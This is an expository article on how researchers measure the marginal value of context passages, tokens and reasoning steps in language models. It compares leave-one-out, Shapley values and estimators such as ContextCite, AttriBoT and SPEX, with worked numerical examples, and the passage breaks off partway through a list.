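# Measuring the Marginal Value of Tokens, Context and Reasoning Steps in Language Models

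## What does it mean for a token, passage or reasoning step to have marginal value?

A large language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most such models are autoregressive. They use the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, one of which is added to the text before the process repeats. The text used in this computation is called the context, and it may include a developer's instructions, a user's question, passages from a search system, and everything the model has written so far. Deleting a sentence from the context may reverse the answer or have no effect. The marginal value of a piece of text is the change in a stated outcome from including it rather than leaving it out, with everything else specified. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) used estimates of this kind to check a model's statements,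 prune long contexts and find text that an attacker had planted.

A forward pass is one run of the model over a text, and it produces the probability of each token given the tokens before it. Multiplying these probabilities over a response gives the probability of the whole response. This product is tiny for anything longer than a few words, so researchers mostly use its logarithm, the log probability, which turns the product into a sum. During generation, the model stores two vectors per layer for every earlier token, a key and a value, in the KV cache. It reuses them for each new token instead of recomputing them.

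Many recent models also write a reasoning trace, intermediate text that comes before the final answer. In *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025), 20 traces from a 14-billion-parameter model working on hard mathematics problems averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. Providers often hide these traces, so outsiders cannot delete individual steps from them. OpenAI's API does not show reasoning tokens, although they take up context and are billed, according to the company's *Reasoning models* documentation. Anthropic returns a summary of its models' reasoning or an empty field, never the raw text.

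### Four choices

*Explaining by Removing* (2020) unifies a large family of explanation methods that remove parts of a model's input. Each method is defined by how it removes those parts, which model behaviour it tracks, and how it summarises the results. For language models, it helps to specify the unit, the intervention, the outcome, and what stays fixed.

The unit is the piece of text being valued. Cohen-Wang and colleagues mostly use sentences, but their definition also allows a document, a paragraph or a single word, and they leave the size of the unit to the application. Bogdan and colleagues also use sentences for reasoning traces, because they consider a sentence more coherent than a token and less likely than a paragraph to combine several steps.

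The intervention is tricky because "not having" a unit can mean several things. Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete the tokens, and note that they could have used a placeholder instead. Deletion shortens the text and shifts the position of everything after the gap, while replacement keeps the positions but adds something new. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026), a study of token-level attribution, tried both replacing the token's embedding (the list of numbers that represents it inside the model) with zeros and replacing the token with a padding token. Its methods came out best or tied for best in all 12 pairings of model and dataset with the padding filler, so the main comparison did not depend on the choice of filler. But *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that autoregressive models never learned to treat a zero vector or a padding token as missing information. Its own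 model did learn to treat a mask token this way, because it was trained to fill in masked tokens at every position.

A serving system can also compress a passage or evict its entries from the KV cache. Evicting a passage differs from deleting it because the cached entries of later tokens, which the model computed while the passage was still present, can retain traces of its content.

A common way to intervene on a reasoning step is to resample, which means cutting the trace just before the step and letting the model continue from there many times. Each continuation to a final answer is called a rollout. Bogdan and colleagues compare rollouts that contain the original sentence with rollouts that have a sentence of different meaning in its place. *Thought Branches* (2025) reports that models often regenerate the replaced idea a few sentences later, so even this comparison may not remove it.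 Bogdan and colleagues also blocked all attention from later tokens to a given sentence in the same traces. The sentence-to-sentence scores from the two methods correlated at only 0.20 on average. Sampling noise lowers that figure, and the methods also measure different things, since blocking attention aims at the direct effect of one sentence on another while resampling captures indirect effects too. The low correlation therefore doesn't prove that either method is broken, but "the importance of this step" is underspecified unless the intervention is named.

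The outcome might be the log probability of a response, the correctness of an answer, or the whole distribution over possible answers. Even closely related outcomes can rank units differently. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) scored prompt tokens with Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up the model's sensitivity to each input as the input moves from a blank baseline to its actual value. It computed these scores for the same output token's probability, log probability and logit (the raw score before the model converts scores to probabilities). The three rankings agreed only moderately, with correlations between 0.47 and 0.62. When units are removed one at a time, switching between probability and log probability cannot reorder them, because a removal that lowers the probability of a response more also lowers its log probability more.

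The last choice is what to hold fixed: the question, the other passages, the model, and perhaps the response itself. For example, to measure the value of context for one statement late in a response, Cohen-Wang and colleagues keep the earlier part of the response unchanged and score only that statement.

### The leave-one-out effect

The simplest measure that follows from these choices is the leave-one-out effect. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, write it for a response R, a query Q and a context C that consists of sources s₁, s₂ and so on:

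log p(R | Q, C) − log p(R | Q, C without sᵢ)

Suppose a user asks what year a town's bridge opened, and the model correctly answers "1932". The prompt contains three passages: a newspaper report of the opening, a council history that gives the same year, and an article about another bridge nearby. The probabilities below are invented, and the logarithms are natural.

| Context | Probability of "1932" | Log probability | Effect of the missing passage |
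|---|---|---|---|
| All three passages | 0.80 | −0.22 | – |
| Without the newspaper report | 0.60 | −0.51 | 0.29 |
| Without the council history | 0.72 | −0.33 | 0.11 |
| Without the article on the other bridge | 0.84 | −0.17 | −0.05 |

An effect of 0.29 means that the answer is about 1.33 times as probable with the newspaper report as without it. The article on the other bridge has a negative effect because the model does slightly better without it. If removing the report and the history together lowers the probability to 0.10, their joint effect is 2.08, more than five times the sum of their separate effects. Leave-one-out makes both passages look dispensable because the model can rely on either one when the other is missing.

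### Scoring the old response or generating a new one

The formula keeps R fixed, so in the reduced runs the model only assigns probabilities to an answer it wrote earlier. A different experiment removes the passage and lets the model write a new answer. In the bridge example, a model that always picks the most probable next token would still answer "1932" after any single removal, because that answer keeps more than half of the probability each time. If the outcome is whether the new answer is correct, all three passages have a value of zero. A long response may also lose much of its probability only because the model would now phrase the same facts differently.

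Nguyen treats how the original output's score changes and what new answers the model generates as separate questions, and holds that a test of which prompt tokens explain a given piece of output has to rescore the original text. That seems right for debugging one particular answer, but someone deciding whether to retrieve a passage cares about the new answers.

A further variant holds the randomness of sampling fixed. Models usually sample their tokens, so two runs on the same prompt can differ. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) separates this randomness from the model's computation with a known trick, which adds a random number from a Gumbel distribution to each candidate token's logit and picks the token with the highest total. This reproduces the model's probabilities exactly. Given an observed text, Ravfogel and colleagues infer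 random numbers that would have produced it, change the model, and reuse the same numbers. The result is what that particular text would have been after the change, whereas ordinary regeneration gives an unrelated new sample. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) does the same with a change of prompt, to produce altered versions of student writing that stay close to the original. The result depends on the assumed sampling mechanism, because, as Ravfogel and colleagues stress, two mechanisms can produce the same distributions of new texts in every case and still give different answers about what one particular text would have become.

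### Subtracting the cost

A passage that helps a little may still not be worth including, because it takes up memory and computing time. Wu and Deng (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Token Economics*, put this into a definition of net value. Stripped of some notation, it is:

net value of unit i = E[utility with i] − E[utility without i] − λ · E[resource cost of i]

E is the expected value given the system's current state, and λ converts resource use into units of utility. Wu and Deng use "without" broadly, counting a token as absent if the system removes, masks, compresses or evicts it.

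In the bridge example, suppose a correct answer has utility 1, any other answer has utility 0, the model samples its answers, and each passage has a weighted cost of 0.10. The newspaper report raises expected utility by 0.20, so its net value is 0.10. The council history raises it by 0.08, for a net value of −0.02, and the article on the other bridge has a net value of −0.14. An operator relying on these values would drop both the history and the article, but each value applies only to removing one passage while keeping the others. Once the history is removed, the report is the only passage with the date, and its gain rises from 0.20 to 0.62.

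### Value for whom, and next to what?

A unit's value depends on the other units present. Wu and Deng call this non-additivity, meaning that the value of a whole context need not equal the sum of the values of its tokens. For example, an instruction may matter only in combination with a later request. The Shapley value accounts for this by averaging a unit's contribution over all orders in which the units could be added, but the average still depends on which units are in the set.

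Marginal value also depends on the model. *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) defines a passage's utility as a model's accuracy with that passage alone minus its accuracy with no passage, and labels passages this way for four models. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, Llama 3.1 8B answered 36% correctly with no passages, 70% with passages that human annotators had marked as evidence, and 80% with the passages that had helped it individually. The 80% is best read as a ceiling, since a passage entered that set only if the model had already answered correctly with it. A more informative result is that passages selected for another model did worse than the human-marked ones.

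One reason for such differences is that models already know different things. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) trained three models on cybersecurity documents and compared how four attribution methods ranked passages before and after the training. The overlap between the two sets of rankings was between 0.34 and 0.56, where 1 means identical. Other side effects of the training may explain some of the change, but scores also drifted downward for the three methods that use log probability, as expected if the passages had become redundant. Trinh and colleagues regard this as a failure of the methods, because a passage that supports the answer ought to keep its credit. Under the definition of marginal value, however, the low score is correct, because the model already knows the fact and removing the passage changes nothing. Their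 standard is better for picking evidence to show a human reader, while marginal value is better for deciding what to cut from a prompt.

Marginal value also depends on the task. Wu and Deng list accuracy, safety, format and user satisfaction among the goals a token may serve, and argue that the weights on these goals encode the preferences of whoever runs the system. For example, a sentence specifying a file format has no value if the grader checks only the facts.

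### Outputs that are also inputs

Classical attribution methods were developed for classifiers, where inputs and outputs are separate. In an autoregressive model, each generated token is an output when the model writes it and an input from then on. In Nguyen's example, the prompt asks for a French translation of "The dog is black", and the response is "Le chien est noir". The preceding words "Le chien est" make an adjective of this sort much easier to predict, but the meaning of "noir" comes from "black" in the prompt.

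Nguyen proposes stating an attribution contract with five entries: the score, what stays fixed, the output to explain, the generation process, and the features that may receive credit. To show that the choice of features matters, Nguyen ran Integrated Gradients on one model's short answers to 120 questions. When every earlier token could receive credit, the model's own generated tokens received 29% of it, the question 25%, the system prompt 10%, and formatting tokens the rest. When Nguyen kept the generated tokens fixed and let only the prompt receive credit, close to half of the five top-ranked prompt tokens changed. The answers were at most 16 tokens long and the test used only one attribution method, so the 29% should not be generalized to long outputs.

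Nguyen calls the resulting mistake the self-attribution fallacy. A developer finds an invented fact in a summary, sees most of the credit on the words just before it, and concludes that the source document played no part. The scores do not support that conclusion because they concern the prediction of the next token from all the preceding text, including the summary's own earlier words.

Reasoning traces raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. Suppose the first step of a trace restates a condition from the prompt. If we delete the condition from the prompt but keep the trace, the final answer may barely change, because the model can still read the condition in the trace. If the model has to write a new trace without the condition, the answer may be much worse. Researchers often speak of a step's advantage, which is the change in the probability of a chosen outcome when the step is added.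 This also depends on whether the later steps are kept the same.

### Relevance, support and price

Search engines traditionally rank passages by relevance, meaning whether the content matches the query, but a relevant passage can have no marginal value. Zhang and colleagues found that only about half of the human-marked passages in two of their datasets helped a given model. When a model could already answer the question, such passages sometimes lowered accuracy slightly. *Beyond Relevance* (2026) argues for keeping a general notion of usefulness alongside the model-specific one, because the general notion transfers better between models.

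Textual support is also distinct from causal effect. Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish contributive attribution, which identifies the sources that caused a statement, from corroborative attribution, which identifies the sources that support it. If a model misreads a sentence and writes something false as a result, the misread sentence has a large leave-one-out effect, but nothing in the context supports the statement. Support also does not depend on the model, since the same sources would support an identical output from another model, as *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) observes.

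Wu and Deng strictly distinguish a token's value from its price, which is what a provider charges for it. A system prompt with safety rules can be very valuable to the operator and never appear on a customer's bill. If the provider charges by token count, the newspaper report and the article about the wrong bridge cost the same when they are equally long, even though the report makes a correct answer more likely and the article makes it less likely.

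## Why is exact measurement so expensive?

Measuring the leave-one-out effects of n units takes n + 1 forward passes, because the model scores the original response once with the full context and once more with each unit missing. A context of 50 paragraphs needs 51 passes if each paragraph is a unit. If that context is 10,000 tokens long, measuring the effect of each token needs 10,001.

The model also has to reprocess almost the whole context in each pass. Liu and colleagues put the total at roughly 2PTn(n − 1) arithmetic operations for a model with P parameters and a context of n units of T tokens each. A 70-billion-parameter model would need about 7 × 10¹⁶ operations to measure the value of 50 paragraphs of 200 tokens each. Measuring the value of every token in the same text would take 1.4 × 10¹⁹, about 200 times as many. Some of this work is redundant, because deleting a paragraph does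 not change the keys and values of the text before it. Reusing those entries from the KV cache should halve the operations, and in practice it made the calculation about 1.6 times as fast.

These figures are for scoring a fixed response. If the outcome is whether a new answer is correct, the model has to write at least one answer per removal, and a person or program has to grade each one. Wu and Deng conclude that exact valuation usually takes too much computation for a system to do while serving a request.

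The n + 1 runs measure only the effect of removing each unit on its own. As with the two passages that dated the bridge, we can't work out the effect of removing two units together from their separate effects. There are 1,225 pairs to test among 50 paragraphs, and almost 50 million among 10,000 tokens.

### Redundant and complementary passages

Suppose a correct answer has value 1, a wrong answer has value 0, and the model always fails without context. The context has two passages, A and B. They are redundant if either alone is enough for a correct answer. They are complementary if the model needs both. For example, the question might be where a bridge's architect was born, when A names the architect and B gives that person's birthplace.

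| | Either passage is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Value with no passage | 0 | 0 |
| Value with one passage | 1 | 0 |
| Value with both passages | 1 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out effect of each passage | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each passage | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The Shapley value averages each passage's contribution over the two orders in which the passages can be added. If the passages are redundant, the first one added contributes 1 and the second contributes nothing. If they are complementary, only the second contributes 1. Each passage comes first in one order and second in the other, so it gets 1/2 in both cases. The two passages together are worth 1 in both cases, but their leave-one-out effects add up to 0 when they are redundant and 2 when they are complementary. In *llmSHAP*, Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) use the complementary case to prove that leave-one-out effects need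 not sum to the total.

The usual argument against leave-one-out is that it undervalues redundant information. If two documents contain the same information, removing either one changes nothing, so both score zero. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (Ye and Yoganarasimhan, 2025) argues that platforms should pay writers whose documents feed into AI-written summaries. It points out that a platform that trusted these scores would drop both documents and lose the information they share. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021) makes the same objection about duplicated representations inside a language model.

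The objection is correct about dropping both passages, but zero is the correct effect of dropping just one. The Shapley value also has a weakness, because it is 1/2 in both columns even though deleting A is harmless when the passages are redundant and ruins the answer when they are complementary.

So the right measure depends on the decision. The leave-one-out effect is needed to decide whether to cut a single passage and keep the rest. But there is good reason to prefer the Shapley value when dividing credit or money among all the passages, since the leave-one-out effect would pay nothing for either of two useful duplicates, which would be strange. Even for payments, Ye and Yoganarasimhan describe the Shapley value as one notion of fairness among several, and mention that another could account for what a document cost to produce.

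Choosing several passages to keep is harder, and ranking them by either measure can select the wrong ones. *MinShap* (2026) gives the example of a chain of three variables in which each influences the next and the third influences the outcome. Once the third is known, the first adds no information, but its Shapley value is still positive because it helps in sets that lack the other two.

Bai and Zhi (2026) calculate how much such rankings can lose when they are used to select training examples for a classifier, in *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* In their idealised model, the examples fall into equal groups and one example covers its whole group. With several examples in every group, all leave-one-out effects are zero and all Shapley values are equal, so taking the top ten by either score amounts to a random draw. If there are ten large groups, a random draw of ten examples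 covers about 6.5 groups on average. A step-by-step method, which picks one example at a time and recalculates what each remaining example would add, covers all ten. In an experiment with ten groups, selection by Shapley value covered 6.0 and the step-by-step method covered 9.7. The same arithmetic would apply to ten facts that each appear in many retrieved passages, if one statement of a fact is enough for the model.

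### The Shapley formula

Let v(S) be the outcome when the context contains only the units in the set S. The Shapley value of unit i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of units in S. There are n! possible orders of n units. In |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! of them, the members of S and no other units come before i. The fraction is therefore the share of orders in which i arrives to find exactly S already there.

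The three passages in the earlier bridge example form eight subsets. The table adds invented probabilities for the subsets not yet covered.

| Passages in the context | Probability of "1932" |
|---|---|
| None | 0.12 |
| Article on the other bridge | 0.10 |
| Council history | 0.66 |
| Newspaper report | 0.78 |
| History and article | 0.60 |
| Report and article | 0.72 |
| Report and history | 0.84 |
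| All three | 0.80 |

The report adds 0.66 to an empty context, 0.18 to the history, 0.62 to the article and 0.20 to both. Weighting these gains by 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3 gives the report a Shapley value of 0.42. The history's value is 0.30 and the article's is −0.04. The three values sum to 0.68, exactly the gain from having all three passages rather than none. The three leave-one-out effects on the same scale sum to only 0.24.

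This exact sum is one of four axioms, and the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all of them. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley Context Pruning*, spell out what the axioms mean for a context:

- **Efficiency:** the scores of all units add up to the value of the full context. A language model can often answer with no context at all, so in practice the sum is the gain over an empty context.
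- **Symmetry:** two sentences that add the same amount to every subset get the same score.
- **Null player:** a sentence that never changes the outcome gets zero.
- **Additivity:** if the outcome is a sum, such as correctness plus faithfulness to the sources, the scores for each part can be calculated separately and added.

Additivity is what allows Ye and Yoganarasimhan to add up a document's value over many user queries and turn it into a payment.

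Exact measurement is difficult because the number of subsets, 2ⁿ, doubles with every additional unit. Twenty passages have 1,048,576 subsets, which would take 12 days to evaluate at one second per run. Fifty paragraphs have about 10¹⁵. Even with only eight product reviews per query, Ye and Yoganarasimhan's test set of 48 queries requires 255 summaries per query, or 12,240 in all, each with its own evaluation.

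### Sampling orders instead of listing subsets

Permutation sampling is the standard alternative to exact measurement. It starts with an empty context, adds the units one at a time in random order, and records how much the outcome changes at each step. After M random orders, a unit's estimate is the average of its M recorded changes. Each order takes about n runs, where n is the number of units, so the total is about M × n runs. The estimate is unbiased, and its variance falls in proportion to 1/M, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) sets out.

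Chen and colleagues give an error bound for this procedure. Suppose every value lies between 0 and B, and the values come from an approximation that is never wrong by more than ε. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every unit's estimate is within

B √( 2 ln(2n/δ) / M ) + 2ε

of its true Shapley value. The first term is sampling error. Each recorded change lies between −B and B, and Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of M independent numbers of this kind can stray from its mean. The n inside the logarithm is there because the bound covers all units at once. The second term is 2ε because each change is the difference between two values, both of which may be wrong by ε.

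With 20 passages, values between 0 and 1, and exact evaluations, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence requires about 5,300 sampled orders. That is roughly 107,000 runs, a tenth of what evaluating every subset would take. Chen and colleagues use 50 orders for about ten units, which is typical of their multi-step questions. The bound then guarantees only that the error is below 0.49. Those 50 orders take 500 evaluations, whereas the exact answer takes 1,024. Real errors are usually much smaller than this worst-case bound, but for contexts this short there is not much reason to sample if each evaluation takes little compute.

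Ranking units with close scores takes especially many runs. Chen and colleagues also derive how many orders are enough to identify the K highest-scoring units correctly. This number grows with the inverse square of the gap between the scores of the last unit kept and the first one dropped. For 20 passages and a gap of 0.02, the formula gives about 134,000 orders, or 2.7 million runs, which is more than the number of subsets.

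Without assumptions about the structure of v, a better way of drawing samples won't improve much on simple permutation sampling. Ye and Yoganarasimhan cite lower bounds that match its performance up to a constant factor. Methods that need less computation make such assumptions, for example by fitting a surrogate to a sample of removals or, as in *MaxShapley* (2025), by restricting how sources can combine.

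It is also unclear how often the extra runs are useful. Chen and colleagues avoid running a language model on every subset by training a small network with 3 million parameters to score sets of sentences. Their Shapley values therefore describe this network, not the language model that later reads the text. They can still compare measures cleanly by keeping the network fixed and changing only the measure.

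One example was built to expose the weakness of leave-one-out. In it, two sentences give a new drug dose, two name the person who issued it, and one withdraws the old dose. The four duplicated sentences had leave-one-out scores between −0.1 and 0.1 but sampled Shapley values between 0.5 and 0.8. The sentence without a duplicate scored 1.2 by leave-one-out and 1.3 by sampled Shapley value.

On ordinary benchmarks, however, the two measures performed almost equally well. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several articles, Shapley scores ranked a supporting sentence above a distractor 78.4% of the time, against 77.9% for leave-one-out, but took more than twice as long to compute. In a test with five sentences planted in a long text, leave-one-out recovered all five in 68.5% of cases on average, while Shapley sampling recovered them in 65.5% with 50 orders and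 68.8% with 1,000. With few orders, sampling noise outweighed the benefit of averaging. Duplicates may be more common in real search results than in these benchmarks, which would favour the Shapley value.

### Random answers

When the outcome depends on a newly sampled answer, v(S) can change from one run to the next, and this breaks the efficiency axiom.

If an order adds A before B, the recorded changes are v(A) − v(∅) and v(A, B) − v(A). In their sum, the two copies of v(A) cancel, leaving the total gain. But if the model writes one answer to measure the effect of adding A and another to measure the effect of adding B, the two values of v(A) may differ, and then the scores no longer add up to the total.

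Naudot and colleagues prove that symmetry and the null-player axiom still hold, though in a rather weak sense. A passage gets a score of zero if the measured values with and without it are equal for every subset. When answers are randomly sampled anew each time, these values will often differ even for an irrelevant passage, which then gets a small score from noise alone.

Caching fixes this by evaluating each subset once and reusing the stored value wherever the subset comes up again. All the terms then cancel, and the axioms hold. Caching also reduces the number of model calls from about n × 2ⁿ to 2ⁿ, or from 10,240 to 1,024 for ten units. But the result is an exact Shapley calculation on one random set of measurements, and starting again with an empty cache would give different scores. Naudot and colleagues warn that users may think the model is less random than it is.

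Averaging several answers per subset brings each value closer to its expected value, but the sums still don't match exactly if the program draws a fresh average each time. The natural solution is to average several answers for each subset and store the result. *MeClear* (2026), a method for clearing the memory of AI agents, similarly keeps the measured values fixed in its proofs, so that efficiency holds exactly for them, and treats the error from sampling orders separately. With ten answers per subset, ten units would again need 10,240 calls, but the scores would be both consistent and less noisy.

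Scoring a fixed response avoids the problem almost entirely, because no sampling takes place and only small numerical differences between runs remain.

Naudot and colleagues tried their variants on GPT-4.1 mini, with prompts that listed four to ten symptoms and asked for a diagnosis. They valued each subset of symptoms by how similar its answer was to the answer for the full list. Cached Shapley scores stayed close to the uncached ones for every number of symptoms, whereas the agreement between leave-one-out scores and the uncached Shapley scores fluctuated. The evidence is modest because it comes from one model on one task, and the uncached scores used as the standard were themselves noisy.

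### All 32 combinations of five components

Researchers can measure every subset when there are few enough units. Liu (2026) did this in *More Is Not Always Better* for five components that developers add to AI agents: planning instructions, tool use, a working memory, structured reasoning and self-reflection. These are larger than passages, but they also take up space in the prompt and interact there. Liu ran all 32 combinations with Llama 3.1 8B on 100 HotpotQA questions and scored each answer from 0 to 1 by its word overlap with the reference answer.

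The exact Shapley values were 0.177 for tool use, 0.028 for reasoning, 0.004 for reflection, −0.016 for memory and −0.029 for planning. Tool use alone scored 0.284, while all five components together scored 0.210. Tool use received part of its credit because agents without it also lacked the instructions for submitting a final answer.

Liu then tested for submodularity, the formal version of diminishing returns. A value function is submodular if a unit never adds more value to a larger set than to a smaller set contained in it. Redundant passages fit this pattern, but complementary passages A and B violate it, because A adds nothing to an empty context and 1 to a context that contains B.

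Submodularity matters for greedy selection, which starts with nothing, adds whichever unit helps most, and repeats until nothing helps. For 20 passages, this takes at most 211 evaluations instead of about a million. If the function is submodular and extra units never hurt, a classic theorem guarantees that a greedy choice of k units achieves at least 63% of the best possible value for k units. The guarantee does not hold without submodularity. Given two passages that help only together, for example, greedy selection stops immediately with an empty context.

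Liu found violations in 183 of 325 comparisons (56%), but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the comparisons all reuse the same 32 scores and the confidence interval for the rate runs from 43% to 66%. If the true gains were equal, noise alone would produce violations about half the time. A model with a fixed effect for each component and no interactions also explained 92% of the variation in the scores.

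The largest violations still illustrate what can go wrong. Adding structured reasoning to tool use lowered the score by 0.068, but adding it to tool use, planning and reflection raised the score by 0.094. The effect changed sign in this way in 18 of the 20 largest violations, although none was statistically significant on its own after correction for multiple comparisons.

Liu's main example does not support the conclusion that greedy selection is unreliable. Liu states that on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, greedy selection starting from tool use stops there, at 22% accuracy, and misses the best combination, which reaches 43%. But the paper's results show 33% for tool use with reflection, so greedy selection would have continued. Adding reasoning to that pair gives the 43%.

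The HotpotQA scores contain a better example. With all five components, the score is 0.210. If components are removed one at a time, the best first removal is memory, which raises the score to 0.254, and removing planning next raises it to 0.271. Removing reasoning would then lower the score to 0.212, and removing reflection instead would lower it to 0.217, so the procedure stops. Removing both would have given 0.284. The difference between 0.271 and 0.284 is small enough to be noise, but step-by-step pruning is risky when, as in these scores, each of two components is worth keeping only because the other is there.

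Developers also cannot measure the 32 combinations once and reuse the results for every model and task. Adding reflection to tool use lowered the score of the 8-billion-parameter model by 0.072 but raised the score of a 70-billion-parameter model by the same amount. With 100 questions per combination, a full set of measurements takes 3,200 agent runs for each model and task, and a sixth component would double that.

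## How can the effect of removing context be estimated with fewer model runs?

A response often depends on only a few sentences of a long context, and removing a paragraph tends to have about the same effect as removing its sentences one at a time. When patterns like these hold, some results can be predicted from others, so measuring every removal is unnecessary. Estimators save model runs by assuming a particular pattern. If a given context doesn't fit that pattern, the scores may be badly wrong and still look normal.

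### Random removals and a linear surrogate

ContextCite, a method by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, removes many sentences at once. In each run, it keeps each sentence with probability 1/2 and drops the rest, and the model computes the probability p of its original response given the remaining text. ContextCite converts p into log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which can take any value. It then fits a surrogate that predicts the log odds by adding up one weight for each sentence kept, and uses each weight as that sentence's score.

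The method fits the weights with LASSO, a linear regression with a penalty that sets most weights to exactly zero, so it can use fewer runs than there are sentences. In one example, Llama 3 8B answered a question about January weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences. After 32 runs, two sentences had weights of 58.1 and 33.9, and a third had 3.1.

If only k of n units matter and their effects are additive, the number of runs needed is on the order of k log n, by a known theorem. Going from 100 sentences to 1,000 raises that number by only half if k stays the same. To see how many sentences matter in practice, Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed them one at a time and counted those that changed a statement's probability by a factor of two or more. In 95% of cases, they found at most 11 such sentences for news summaries and at most 6 for questions about Wikipedia articles. Because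 they removed only one sentence at a time, this count misses sentences whose information is repeated elsewhere.

The tests of ContextCite covered Llama 3 8B and Phi-3-mini on three datasets, with 32 to 256 runs. They measured how far the response's log probability fell after removing the top-scoring sentences, and whether the scores correctly ranked the effects of random removals. With 32 runs, ContextCite generally matched or beat scores from attention, gradients, text similarity and leave-one-out. It was less accurate when the units were single words, perhaps because a statement depends on many words, which also depend heavily on each other.

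Ignoring the log odds and the penalty, each ContextCite weight is the effect of adding a unit, averaged equally over all subsets of the other units, so it doesn't estimate the unit's leave-one-out effect. With only two passages, this average equals the Shapley value. A linear surrogate's weights can't distinguish redundant passages from complementary ones, because the average is 1/2 in both cases, even though the leave-one-out effects are 0 for redundant passages and 1 for complementary ones.

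Kernel SHAP estimates Shapley values by weighting the runs differently in the same regression. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that it identified influential sentences less well than equal weighting did, especially with few runs.

They expect the surrogate to fail when many sources contain the same information. If five sentences state the same fact and any one of them is enough, a random removal drops all five only once in 32 times. A set of 32 runs would have a 36% chance of containing no such removal, which would leave the surrogate with no evidence that the fact matters.

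The method can also fail on statements that follow from earlier ones. If a response gives a birth year and then an age, the method may find no source for the age, because the model can work it out from the year it has just written. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest holding back a few removals to test the surrogate's predictions. This takes few extra model runs and is worth doing, but with five duplicates the held-back runs would probably miss the problem too.

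Attributing a response with 32 runs takes about 32 times as much computation as generating it, although the runs can happen in parallel. The same runs can also be used to attribute every statement in the response.

### Removing groups and using a smaller model

Liu and colleagues' AttriBoT system approximates the leave-one-out effects themselves. It reuses cached keys and values, which changes the results only through rounding, but it saves more computation through two approximations.

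The first is to remove whole groups before single units. AttriBoT measures the effect of removing each paragraph, joins the paragraphs with the largest effects into a shorter context, and then measures the effect of removing each sentence from that context. Suppose a document has ten paragraphs of five sentences each, and the method keeps two paragraphs. It then needs ten removals from the full text and ten from a text one fifth as long, instead of 50 from the full text. By Liu and colleagues' formula for estimating computation, this takes about 4.5 times less computation.

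The shortcut assumes that a paragraph's effect is close to the sum of its sentences' effects. For Llama 3.1 70B on HotpotQA, the correlation between the two was 0.97. A paragraph with one helpful and one harmful sentence could still look unimportant because their effects cancel out.

AttriBoT can also replace the model with a smaller one from the same family. The smaller model only computes how probable the large model's answer is with and without each sentence. On HotpotQA, scores from an 8-billion-parameter model correlated at 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter model, and scores from a 1-billion-parameter model correlated at 0.88. These correlations probably depend mostly on the few sentences with large effects, so they are weak evidence that the models rank the other sentences in the same order.

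A more careful version uses the smaller model only to shortlist sentences, then scores them with the large model. The ten sentences that the 8-billion-parameter model ranked highest included 85% of those with unusually large effects on the 70-billion-parameter model.

The savings from different techniques multiply when they are combined. Using a model with 1 billion parameters instead of 70 billion reduces the arithmetic 70-fold, and adding the grouping from the example above brings the reduction to about 320-fold. In Liu and colleagues' tests, combinations of these techniques ran more than 300 times as fast as exact leave-one-out and about 30 times as fast as generating the response.

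AttriBoT also reports matching ContextCite's accuracy with orders of magnitude less compute. But it measures accuracy by agreement with leave-one-out effects, whereas ContextCite's weights estimate average effects over random removals. The comparison therefore shows which method to use for leave-one-out effects, but not which scores are better for other purposes.

If two paragraphs contain the same fact, the grouping step may discard both before the model scores any sentences. This is less likely when both copies are in one paragraph, because they are removed together. A smaller model may also have learned fewer facts than the large one and therefore depend more on the context. It would then overrate passages that contain only facts the large model has already learned.

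### Units that matter together

A linear surrogate also fails on a sentence like "Her acting never fails to impress". Removing either "never" or "fails" makes the review negative, but removing both leaves it positive. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) extends the surrogate to include such interactions.

They write the model's output as a sum with one coefficient for every set of units:

f(S) = Σ F(T) · (−1)^|S ∩ T|

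Here S is the set of units kept, and the sum runs over all sets T. Each coefficient F(T) enters with a plus sign if S contains an even number of the units in T, and with a minus sign otherwise. This is a Fourier transform for functions of subsets. For two units, with idealised values of 0 and 1, it gives:

| | Either unit is enough | Both are needed | Double negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value with neither unit | 0 | 0 | 1 |
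| Value with one unit | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Value with both units | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Coefficient of each unit | −1/4 | −1/4 | 0 |
| Coefficient of the pair | −1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

A linear surrogate cannot distinguish redundant units from complementary ones because their single-unit coefficients are the same. The pair's coefficient separates the two cases because its sign is opposite in each. Once the large coefficients are known, Shapley values and leave-one-out effects can be calculated from formulas without further model runs.

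There are 2ⁿ coefficients, so SPEX assumes that only a few are large and that these involve few units, usually no more than five. It chooses its removals so that the large coefficients can be read off:

1. It runs the model on a family of 256 related removal patterns. The results reveal 256 sums, each of which mixes many coefficients. If few coefficients are large, many of the sums contain only one large coefficient.
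2. It repeats the family with certain units switched, so that kept units are removed and removed units are kept. A coefficient changes sign if its set contains an odd number of the switched units. Each repeat therefore gives one clue about which units are in the set.
3. It chooses the switches according to an error-correcting code, as used in digital communication, so that the clues identify the set even if noise spoils a few of them.

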